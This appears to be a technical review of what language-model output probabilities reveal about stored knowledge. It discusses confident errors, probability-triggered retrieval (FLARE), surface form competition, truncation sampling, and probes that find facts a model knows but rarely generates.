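Suppose a model's reasoning about Tavoria reaches the correct answer, New Carrow Bay, in 60% of samples and a wrong one, Port Alder, in 40%. If the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer it reached, every answer looks nearly certain, although only about 60% are right. One can see the uncertainty only by sampling the reasoning several times.

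*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a partial workaround for Gemini 3 Flash and the thinking mode of Qwen 235B. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at 95% of its length, asked for a single-token answer, and recorded the probability of each option. They then adjusted these probabilities using a separate set of questions. They acknowledge that the model had already committed to an answer by then, so the method may remove only part of the bias. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, also warns that an answer can be highly probable after faulty reasoning. Improbable tokens earlier in the reasoning may be a better sign of an error.

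Another option is to have the model state its confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes an expected confidence from the probabilities of the digits a model could write after "0.". On questions from the same distribution as the training data, AUROC was 0.836, and it rose to 0.877 with a training method called CalibSFT. On other questions, CalibSFT improved the Brier score from 0.312 to 0.228. Always stating 0.5 would score 0.25, so without CalibSFT the model's stated confidence was worse than that constant. Because these figures are based on the model's rating of its answer rather than the probability of the answer's own tokens, they can't show whether the good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues measured extends to reasoning models.

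### Searching when a token is improbable

If low probability means missing knowledge, a program can use it to decide when to look something up. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built such a program, called FLARE, around a GPT-3.5 model. After an initial search based on the user's request, it writes one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without using retrieved documents.
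2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the program keeps the sentence.
3. Otherwise, the program turns the draft into a search query, either by masking the improbable tokens or by having another model write a question about them.
4. The model writes the sentence again with the retrieved documents in its prompt.

Suppose the model drafts a sentence saying that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, and the university's name has a low probability. The program can then search for "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" and give the model a chance to correct the name to the University of Delaware.

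Jiang and colleagues justify the threshold by arguing that large models tend to be well calibrated and that low probability often indicates a lack of knowledge. The evidence they cite is weaker than this suggests. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, by the same first author, found that three models were poorly calibrated before any correction. Kadavath and colleagues got their best results with lettered options rather than free text. Even if a model were perfectly calibrated, we couldn't tell from a low probability alone whether missing knowledge was the cause.

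FLARE nevertheless did better than the alternatives on the main tests. The scores below are percentages of exactly correct answers, except for the summary scores, which measure factual consistency.

| Task | No search | One search | Search at every sentence, using the previous sentence | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions (2WikiMultihopQA) | 28.2 | 39.4 | 39.0 | 51.0 |
| Common-sense questions (StrategyQA) | 72.9 | 68.6 | 71.0 | 77.3 |
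| Ambiguous questions (ASQA) | 33.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| Ambiguous questions with a hint | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
| Summaries (WikiAsp) | 47.1 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 53.4 |

Each test used at most 500 examples, so FLARE's leads of about a point on ASQA and WikiAsp could be due to chance. FLARE brought no significant gains on two other datasets, one of short dialogue turns and one of long answers to open-ended questions.

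On the two-step questions, most of the improvement came from better search queries. When the program searched at every sentence regardless of probability, using the draft of the next sentence as the query instead of the previous sentence raised the score from 39.0 to 48.8. Varying θ had a smaller effect. The score on these questions levelled off once the program searched for more than 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, the score fell when the program searched for more than half of them.

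These results support leaving high-probability sentences alone. They don't show that the model lacked the facts in the sentences it looked up, since a needless search may do no harm beyond taking extra time and computation. The rule is also easy to trigger by accident. If 3% of tokens fall below θ for harmless reasons, such as a choice between synonyms, a 25-token sentence has a 53% chance of containing at least one such token, assuming they occur independently.

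*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that FLARE and a similar method, DRAGIN, can search only after the model has shown uncertainty in its output. Another method, Self-RAG, instead trains the model to produce a special token when it should search. When the model makes an error with high probability, a threshold triggers no search at all, which is worse than a late one.

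### Confident errors about known facts

A probability threshold can catch every gap in a model's knowledge only if missing knowledge always lowers the probability of its answers. Earlier experiments show that it doesn't always do so. Zucchet and colleagues' network made confident predictions about people who weren't in its training data, and one of Kang and colleagues' models put about half its probability on a single answer letter when it lacked the knowledge to pick the right one.

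Models also make confident errors about facts they can state correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They counted a fact as known if a model gave the right answer in all six attempts, one greedy and five sampled. They then asked the same question with different text around it. One prompt sounded like a child asking for help with a school project. Another, with deliberate spelling mistakes, described a hard test in which Bob, the weaker of two students, had to answer and needed only half marks to pass.

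For the answers that were now wrong, the researchers measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. They set the certainty threshold at the value that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it. Certainty was about as high for the larger Gemma model's errors as for the smaller one's.

Because a model asked to play a weak student could be expected to make mistakes, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) also tested more ordinary prompts, including instructions to be accurate. The error rates were only slightly lower than with the Bob prompt. Across all the prompts, models got 3% to 14% of the known questions wrong. For example, when told to be truthful and accurate, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

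With the realistic prompts, 9% to 43% of these errors were above the certainty threshold. Mistral 7B made confident errors on roughly 0.9% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 3.6% of those from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Confident errors are therefore a large share of the errors on known facts but a small share of all answers about them.

The definition of "known" is not very strict. A model that gets a fact right 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, will get it right on all six attempts about half the time. *HACK* checked its labels by adding a vector to the model's activations, pointing from typical wrong answers towards typical right ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors about known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had failed in all six attempts. The difference supports the labels,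 although most errors of both kinds remained.

First-token probability is also an imperfect measure of certainty. If a model gives "New" a high probability as the start of a town's name but gives no continuation a high probability, a wrong answer can look more certain than it is. The other two measures are the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens and semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of sampled answers. Both also showed confident errors, though at different rates.

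These errors alone do not show that the models are badly calibrated. The model in the ten-answer example is perfectly calibrated, yet one of its four wrong answers (25%) has a probability of 0.8. Confident errors are even less surprising among questions that a model answers correctly about 95% of the time, because high probabilities are mostly justified there.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* provides good evidence that confident errors are not random. For each model, the researchers compared the questions that led to confident errors under the child prompt with those that did so under the Bob prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that led to a confident error under either prompt did so under both, compared with 3.6% for randomly chosen errors. Some questions therefore repeatedly lead to confident errors, and a program that abstains only below a confidence threshold will keep missing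 those errors.

The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models is less clear. With the child prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues interpret this as poorer calibration in the tuned version. But when they fitted thresholds to the models in *HACK*, the tuned version had a larger share of errors above the threshold on TriviaQA (22.4% against 17.6%) and a smaller share on Natural Questions (28.7% against 39.6%). Part of the difference with the child prompt is therefore probably due to the tuned version giving higher probabilities to right and wrong answers alike.

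### When a common association displaces a rarer fact

Some confident errors may occur because a common association outweighs a rarer fact, as when models chose Einstein over Fermi despite the word "not". Zhang, Li and colleagues studied this effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025). When they asked a Qwen model for a famous African researcher in machine learning, it answered Yoshua Bengio, apparently because "machine learning" outweighed "African". They also asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when the box was opened. It correctly answered 0%, but when they described the box at greater length, it answered 50%, as in the usual thought experiment with a living cat.

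To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. The sequences came in pairs of groups that shared some tokens but differed in a distinguishing part and in the answer that followed. One group was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. An error meant giving the common group's answer to a sequence from the rare group. The researchers divided the rate of these errors by the rate at which the model correctly recalled the common group, and found that this relative rate R followed a logarithmic law:

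R = α log(P / P_c)

Here P is the ratio of the common group's frequency to the other group's, and α and P_c are fitted constants. Each doubling of P adds the same amount to R. The relative rate also rose with the logarithm of model size, and with the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinguishing part. A single word such as "dead" is therefore easier to overlook in a long prompt.

The law fitted to artificial sequences also predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8%. It can't hold for every value of P, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate can't exceed 100%. It is also hard to apply to real pre-training data, because nobody can count precisely how often a huge corpus expresses a given fact. The examples from commercial models are single prompts and give no error rates.

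The training data in these experiments contained the rarer facts, so missing data did not cause the errors. Zhang and colleagues' main results are error rates, which don't show how probable the wrong answers were, but a simple calculation suggests they could be very probable. If a model ignored the distinguishing part of the prompt and otherwise matched the frequencies in its training data, it would give the common answer a probability of P/(P + 1), where P is the ratio of the common group's frequency to the rare group's. That is 0.67 when P is 2 and 0.99 when P is 100. A probability threshold would then be least useful where the imbalance is greatest.

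A decoding method called CoDA gives some evidence that the model can still produce the rarer answer. It looks for a neglected part of the prompt, removes it, and compares how probable each next token is with and without it. For tokens that are plausible in both cases, the score is

score(token) = log P(token | full prompt) − log P(token | prompt without the neglected part)

Suppose "Bengio" has a probability of 0.5 when the prompt includes the word "African" and 0.6 when it doesn't, while an African researcher's name has 0.1 with the word and 0.01 without it. CoDA scores each name by the natural log of the ratio between its two probabilities. The scores are −0.18 and 2.30, so CoDA picks the African researcher, although "Bengio" is five times as probable when the word is included. With Llama 2 7B, the method raised accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8% on artificial sequences and from 41.4% to 65.0%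 on questions about time. In the cases it corrected, the prompt or the model's parameters already contained the information needed for the right answer, but greedy decoding had not produced that answer.

### Does training on Unknown facts make errors more confident?

Kang and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment showed that fine-tuning can change how much probability a model puts on a guess. Sun and colleagues' priming results and Kaplan and colleagues' memory model make it plausible that training on Unknown facts leads to more confident errors.

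The fall in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues measured leaves open whether training on Unknown facts makes wrong answers more probable, and not just more frequent. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model gives the right answer, New Carrow Bay, a probability of 0.5 and a wrong answer, Port Alder, 0.3. If New Carrow Bay drops to 0.2 while Port Alder stays at 0.3, the model can switch to Port Alder without giving it any more probability than before. If Port Alder rises to 0.9, the model makes the same mistake with high probability. Accuracy falls by one answer in both cases, but a threshold that flags answers below 0.5 would catch only the first mistake.

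## What besides missing knowledge lowers an output's probability?

Ordinary features of language, questions and training can lower an answer's probability even when the model has learned the fact. A program that flags every answer with a probability below 0.5 will therefore flag some correct ones. In the first example, New Carrow Bay, the invented capital of Tavoria, had a probability of only 0.36, although greedy decoding returned it every time.

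### Long answers

Long answers score low because token probabilities multiply, and the usual correction is to take their geometric mean. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) compared this average with the raw product on multiple-choice questions, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models to score the options. With the largest GPT-3 model, averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the ending of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on an easy school-science test.

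The correction may help partly because a model gives slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step. If this excess is 2% per token, the probability of a 20-token answer falls by about a third, regardless of the model's knowledge.

But averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence naming Port Alder as the capital, with a probability of 0.2 for "Port" and 0.99 for each of the other tokens. The geometric mean is 0.84. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.8 for each token has a lower mean, 0.80, even though neither token is as improbable as "Port".

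### One answer, many wordings

A correct answer can have a low probability because other correct wordings compete with it, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. Suppose a model is asked for the most populous nation in North America and gives "USA" a probability of 0.5, "United States" 0.4, "Canada" 0.01 and "U.S. of A." 0.0005. About 90% of the probability is on the right country. But if the only options are "U.S. of A." and "Canada", choosing the more probable one gives Canada. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3 makes this mistake.

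Their remedy is to divide by how probable the wording is in general:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | a short generic prompt)

The generic prompt might be "the answer is:". If "Canada" has a probability of 0.02 after this prompt and "U.S. of A." has 0.00001, their scores are 0.5 and 50, so the correct answer, "U.S. of A.", scores higher. At each of eight model sizes, this scoring method was best or tied for best on more than 60% of 16 tests.

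The improvement doesn't prove that competition between wordings was the problem. Holtzman and colleagues tested this with questions in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They reversed each question, so that the model scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is then the same for both options, so wordings can't compete. They concluded that competition was the main reason plain probability had done badly. But reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probability by only 0.7 points on average over the eight models, while their score raised it by 2.9 points on the original questions. The reversal also makes some sentences less natural, so the test is rough.

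Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much harm competition could do at most. It cannot change which option a model picks if

1 − (total probability of the listed options) < P(top option) − P(second option)

In their example, the right answer to a question about submerging oneself in water is "whirlpool bath", which has a probability of 0.55, while "puddle" has 0.35. This leaves only 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath".

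In multiple-choice tests, a suitable prompt nearly removes competition between wordings of the same answer, but it doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. When instruction-tuned models saw the options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions on each of three datasets. Listing the options led some base models to put more probability on them but made those models less accurate. A closed-book question gives the model no list to copy from, so the probability of one answer can still be split among "New Carrow Bay", "The city of New Carrow Bay" and other wordings until someone groups them by meaning.

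### Several good answers

Some questions have more than one right answer. If a model has learned the names of all 20 towns in Tavoria and someone asks it to name one, it may give each a probability of 0.05. A model that has learned nothing about Tavoria could also give 0.05 to each of 20 invented names.

An ambiguous question also lowers an output's probability. A model asked for the capital of Georgia may give Tbilisi 0.6 and Atlanta 0.4 because the question could refer to the country or the US state. The entropy of this distribution is 0.97 bits, nearly the maximum for two options, although the model knows both capitals. Adding "the US state" to the question could raise Atlanta to 0.99 without changing what the model knows about geography.

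Randomness should also lower an output's probability. For the roll of a fair die, the right probability of each face is one in six. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) tested how closely GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model match such probabilities. They used ten requests, five for a random event and five for a choice from a set. They sent each request five times unchanged and five times with an added word or phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The table gives the average probability of the answer the model chose, first without the addition and then with it.

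| Request | Probability if all outcomes are equal | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Roll a six-sided die | 0.167 | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.30 → 0.59 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.40 → 0.13 | 0.60 → 0.99 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 → 0.20 | 0.98 → 0.40 |
| Pick a month and day | 0.0027 | 0.36 → 0.028 | 0.60 → 0.60 |

Both models gave only possible outcomes, but they answered heads for every coin flip and 4 for every die roll. Both could state the correct probabilities when asked. A model can apparently describe a distribution without its outputs following it.

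The coin and the die are the fairest tests, because "Pick a Shakespeare play" doesn't call for a random choice. Always picking *Hamlet* is wrong only if the prompt includes "uniformly at random". DeepSeek's reported probabilities for the die may not be the ones the service used to draw its answers. If 4 really had average probabilities of 0.30 and 0.59, ten 4s in a row would occur less than once in 5,000 attempts.

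A low probability can therefore be correct when the outcome is random, but these models mostly gave probabilities that were too high. GPT-4.1, for example, gave 0.96 to one result of a hypothetical die roll. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar concentration of probability after reinforcement learning from human preferences, but Toney-Wails and Wails tested no base models, so they can't show that such training was the cause.

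### Two kinds of uncertainty, one distribution

Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from sources such as chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, can produce the same probabilities. Suppose one fair coin was tossed yesterday and is hidden under a cup, and another will be tossed tomorrow. An ideal model gives heads a probability of 0.5 for each coin, with an entropy of 1 bit. Lifting the cup would show how yesterday's coin landed, but no fact available today would show how tomorrow's will land.

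Because the two distributions are identical, no formula applied to either one alone, including entropy, can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Distinguishing them requires more information, such as the model's answers to other questions on the same subject or its internal activations.

Not every cause fits into the two categories. Researchers usually count ambiguity as aleatoric, but the person who asked about Georgia knows which place they meant, so one follow-up question would settle it. Competing wordings involve uncertainty only about how to state the fact. To judge whether to trust an answer, it helps to know what information, if any, would raise its probability, such as a fact about the world or a clearer question.

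### When the right output is an unusual string

Even when a task has exactly one correct output and the model isn't missing any facts, the task becomes harder if that output is improbable text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher, using the same decoding rule throughout. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one.

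Bayes' rule suggests how this can happen:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose the coded message favours the correct but odd sentence over a more ordinary one by 20 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common in text. The ordinary sentence is then 5 times as likely as the correct one, which has a probability of about 0.17. Training on ordinary text can have a similar effect even if the model doesn't carry out this calculation.

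McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but it was still more accurate on probable examples and needed fewer reasoning tokens for them. Current models are much stronger, so this result may not hold for them. If a model can write and run a short decoding program, its accuracy need not depend on how probable the message is.

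The same effect probably applies to facts. If Tavoria's capital had a very strange name, a model might learn it and still give it less probability than a familiar-sounding rival. In factual tests, this effect is hard to separate from ignorance because the answers to obscure questions are often rare names. The cipher separates the two because decoding a message requires no stored fact about its content. Rarity may also explain why Holtzman and colleagues' score improved accuracy more than removing competing wordings did. The score divides by an answer's general probability, which corrects for a rare string whether or not it has paraphrases.

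### Noise in the tail

Most of the many thousands of tokens in a model's vocabulary are wrong at any given step. The model still gives each of them a probability above zero, because a zero for a token that does come next in the training text would make the training loss infinite. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), Hewitt, Manning and Liang treat a model's output as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a smoothing distribution that spreads a little probability across all tokens.

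The smoothing only slightly lowers the probability of a short correct answer. If bad tokens hold 1% of the probability at each step, a five-token answer loses about 5% of its probability, but a sampled text of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad token. The smoothing therefore explains strange tokens in sampled text better than it explains a correct answer's low probability.

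Truncation methods remove the tail before sampling, so they need a rule for where it begins. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. Hewitt and colleagues found that when a document starts with "Donald", top-p could cut every next word except "Trump", although many other surnames are possible. They proposed a threshold that depends on the entropy at each step.

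*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced min-p, a rule that cuts tokens whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 0.095 if the top token has a probability of 0.95, so a token with 0.02 is cut. If 50 tokens have 0.02 each, the threshold is 0.002 and they are all kept, which makes sense because each is as good a choice as any other.

*Turning Up the Heat* claimed that min-p produced better and more varied text than earlier methods. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch disputed this in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025). They reanalysed the original human ratings and found no advantage for min-p. On benchmarks, it did no better than other methods given the same amount of tuning. Their criticism concerns how min-p compares with other ways of cutting the tail, and doesn't challenge the view that the tail contains noise.

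### Improbable words that help

Some useful words also have low probability. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, trained models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They studied words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which a model may sample rarely but which can start a new line of reasoning. Training lowers the probability of tokens in failed solutions, and failed solutions contain many of these words. Under standard training, "wait" gradually stopped appearing where it had low probability and appeared mainly where the model already gave it high probability.

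Rewarding the model for high entropy did not solve this, because it also made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" appear more often. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 23.3% accuracy on five mathematics tests with the entropy reward and 48.6% without it.

Huang and colleagues instead use probability to separate useful words from noise. Among tokens with a probability below 0.1, the useful words they examined had a higher average probability than the irrelevant ones throughout training. They therefore apply the min-p rule, which sets the threshold at a fixed fraction of the top token's probability, and use a fraction of 0.02. If the top token has a probability of 0.9, the threshold is 0.018, so "wait" at 0.03 counts as useful and "cost" at 0.002 counts as noise.

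The method then removes the noise tokens, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and penalises the model if it pushes any of those probabilities towards zero. The penalty applies only to tokens among the least probable 0.5% or 1% in a training batch, and only when the reward signal would make them less probable.

With Qwen3-14B, this method reached an average accuracy of 60.2%, compared with 57.5% for the next best method and 57.4% for standard training. The lead is small, and each figure is the best score from a training run, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. Stronger evidence is that training collapsed when the researchers removed the noise filter, so treating all improbable tokens alike was harmful.

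Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. They compared averages for words they had chosen as examples, and a word's usefulness depends on its context; "cost", for example, would rarely be noise in a problem about prices.

### Hesitation in reasoning

In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at improbable tokens in the reasoning of nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the most frequent, such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", could have been swapped for other words without changing the argument. Others, such as "confuse", "messed" and "misunderstood", expressed confusion or doubt.

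They interpret the low probability of the second group as genuine uncertainty about the reasoning. This inference is plausible but less direct than it looks. A low probability for "confuse" means that the model was unlikely to write that word at that point, but the sentence would express confusion equally clearly if the word had been probable.

The researchers measured confidence in a whole solution by averaging the probabilities of its least probable 10% of tokens. They chose 10% because it best separated right from wrong solutions, whether the right ones had higher or lower confidence. For three of the nine models, wrong solutions had higher confidence than right ones on average over six tests, so a rule that trusted higher-confidence solutions would have favoured wrong ones. The same reversal occurred in 24 of the 54 combinations of model and test.

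Repetition can also raise this measure of confidence. After solving a simple problem, Phi-4-Reasoning sometimes kept writing "We'll produce answer" for thousands of characters. Each repetition made the next one easier to predict, so a solution with obviously degenerate text was among the model's most confident.

### What one improbable token can show

Tokens that carry facts tend to be improbable even in ordinary writing. In *SH2*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 2 7B on 1,000 news articles and picked out the words it gave the lowest probability. Nouns, proper nouns and adjectives were especially overrepresented among them. Prepositions were 60 times as common as superlative adjectives in the articles overall, but only ten times as common among the least probable 1% of words. A name in a news report is hard to predict because it is new information, so its low probability is not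 evidence that the report is wrong.

When a model writes the text itself, a token's low probability means that most of the probability went to other tokens, but it doesn't show which ones. If "New" has a probability of 0.3 after "The capital of Tavoria is", the remaining 0.7 could be divided among other tokens in very different ways.

| Where the remaining 0.7 goes | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| "the" and "a", which begin longer descriptions of the same town | Choice of wording |
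| "Port" and "Lake", which begin the names of other towns | Missing or weak knowledge, or more than one right answer |
| Thousands of tokens with tiny probabilities | An open choice of continuation, or noise |

The alternatives can therefore rule out some causes. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues used them this way in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which introduced claim-conditioned probability, a measure that ignores tokens that neither repeat nor contradict a claim. Wu and colleagues later used the same measure. But when the alternatives are other towns, they can't show whether the model lacks knowledge. If Tavoria's parliament met in New Carrow Bay and its government sat in Port Alder, a well-informed model might divide its probability between the two exactly as a poorly informed one would.

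A single improbable token is enough reason to take a small precaution, such as FLARE's search, but not to label a fact as unknown, because that requires knowing why the probability was low.

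## Can a model know a fact and still give it almost no probability?

When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability close to zero and gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. The B58 is a bus, but BMW has an engine with the same name. In 1,000 sampled answers, the model sometimes wrote "Volvo", which also counts as right, but never "Volvo Buses". Yet a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations scored both right answers above every wrong one. The example comes from *Inside-Out*, in which Gekhman and colleagues measured how often models store facts that their output probabilities don't reflect.

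### Knowledge as a ranking

*Inside-Out* compares every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and defines the model's knowledge of the fact as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Suppose a model gives the capital of Tavoria the following scores.

| Answer | Output probability | Internal score |
|---|---|---|
| New Carrow Bay (right) | 0.0001 | 0.40 |
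| Port Alder | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Lake Orrin | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Port Senn | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Port Wick | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

Pairing the right answer with each of the four wrong ones gives four pairs. By output probability, New Carrow Bay ranks above only Port Wick, so K is 0.25. By the internal score, it ranks above all four wrong answers, so K is 1, which counts as full knowledge in the study. Yet this model would have only about a 10% chance of writing New Carrow Bay even once in 1,000 attempts.

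A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any score based on output probabilities. K depends only on how a score ranks the answers, not on how far apart the scores are. In the Volvo example, the classifier gave "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065, which is the right order, though both scores are low and close together.

### What the activations add

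Gekhman and colleagues used three scores based on output probabilities: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability corrected for length, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. Their internal score came from a linear classifier. After the model has read the question and a candidate answer, the classifier uses a weighted sum of the activations at one layer to estimate the chance that the answer is right.

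The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these are hard to guess and have one clear answer. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers at a temperature of 1 to each question, and another model graded them. If the model had not produced the dataset's answer, the study added it to the candidates. This was necessary for 64% of questions.

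The classifier gave a higher K than the best output score for all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, the difference between a K of 0.5 and one of 0.7, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output score, and its strong performance in Llama largely explains the small gap there. Models can therefore confirm some answers that they are unlikely to write.

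For 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. That share falls to 7.2% if we count only right answers with a probability below 0.01.

The questions about spouses had roughly 240 different candidate answers each, so a random ranking would put the right one first less than once in 200 questions. The classifier put it first for about one in six of the questions that the model never answered correctly.

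Sampling more answers recovers few of these facts. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and letting the classifier choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates, the classifier chose correctly for 32.0% of the questions. The model had stored enough information to identify those additional answers but hadn't generated them in any of the samples.

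### Can the model use what the classifier finds?

A trained classifier might detect something the network doesn't use when it answers. It might even have learned the facts itself, but that is unlikely here. It was trained on 2,000 other questions and performed nearly as well when trained on only 1,000, so it must have learned a general difference between right and wrong answers.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier mostly on questions that the model could answer, pairing the model's right greedy answer with a wrong one sampled at a higher temperature. If they had taken right answers from easy questions and wrong answers from hard ones, the classifier could have learned to recognise hard questions instead of wrong answers. The test also avoids this problem, because the classifier ranks candidate answers to the same question.

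The activations therefore contain information about which answer is right. But the classifier reads them after the network has processed the candidate answer. The words "Volvo Buses" may bring up an association with the B58 that the question alone does not, much as a person may recognise a director's name on a list without being able to recall it. The experiment is evidence that the network can recognise the right answer, but it may still be unable to produce that answer from the question.

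The size of the gap is also less certain than its existence, because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled answers while P(True) had no such training. A model trained to judge answers might close part of the gap without storing any new facts. The 9% figure may also be flawed. The added answer is always a real name, while some of the model's own rare samples may be invented, so the classifier could favour the added answer partly because it sounds real. Adding real but wrong names that the model had never sampled would test this.

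There is some evidence that networks can use this kind of information. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues steered activations towards right answers and corrected some errors about facts the model knew. Most of these errors remained, so the classifier probably detects more information than such a simple intervention can make the network use.

### Encoded but not recalled

Another way to look for stored facts is to give the model a better cue. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* using only models' answers, so they could include commercial models whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

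| | What the model receives | When it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The Wikipedia passage up to the words "Bobby Paterson", either to complete or with a question at the end | It is usually right in at least one of the two versions |
| Recall | Short questions without the passage, two asking for the bassist and two for the band | It is usually right on all four questions |

"Usually right" means that, of eight answers sampled at a temperature of 1, more than half of the gradable ones were correct. The researchers ran the encoding test only without reasoning, since reasoning could let the model work out an answer from other facts. They ran the recall test both with and without reasoning. The remaining four questions were multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

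Calderon and colleagues collected more than four million answers from 13 models. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary of the study, puts these recall failures at 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would appear to encode 99% of facts and recall only 66%. Real results for the same fact are not independent, but the example shows how large the effect could be.

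The results for each direction allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when scored only on the two questions in the passage's own direction, such as those asking for the bassist, so it failed on about 17% even without the reverse questions. It recalled 74% when scored only on the reverse questions.

Models did worse when a question's direction was reversed, a problem known as the reversal curse, while rewording the question made no significant difference. The reversal curse largely disappeared when models could choose from four options. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse multiple-choice questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the link in both directions but struggle to produce the answer in one of them. However, a weaker association might also be enough to pick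 the right answer out of four, so the result doesn't show that both directions are stored equally well.

Larger models encode more facts, but they don't necessarily recall a larger share of what they encode. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that failed the encoding test fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Failures to recall encoded facts became more common as models grew, reaching 40% of all facts when the models answered without reasoning.

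### Does the passage give the answer away?

The encoding test assumes that a model completing a passage recalls the answer from memory. But a passage of about 100 words could contain enough clues for the model to guess the answer. The example passage gives the band's city and founding year and names three other members, which narrows the choice of bassist considerably.

The researchers used a model to select facts that the passage did not make easy to guess, then checked the selection with three further prompts and kept about a third of the candidates. The smallest Gemma model failed 85% of the time, which also suggests that the passages rarely make the answer obvious. But a frontier model is better at both remembering and guessing from clues, so the small model's failures are weak evidence about the models with the highest encoding scores. Passages about events after a model's training ended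 would be a better check, because the model could only succeed by guessing.

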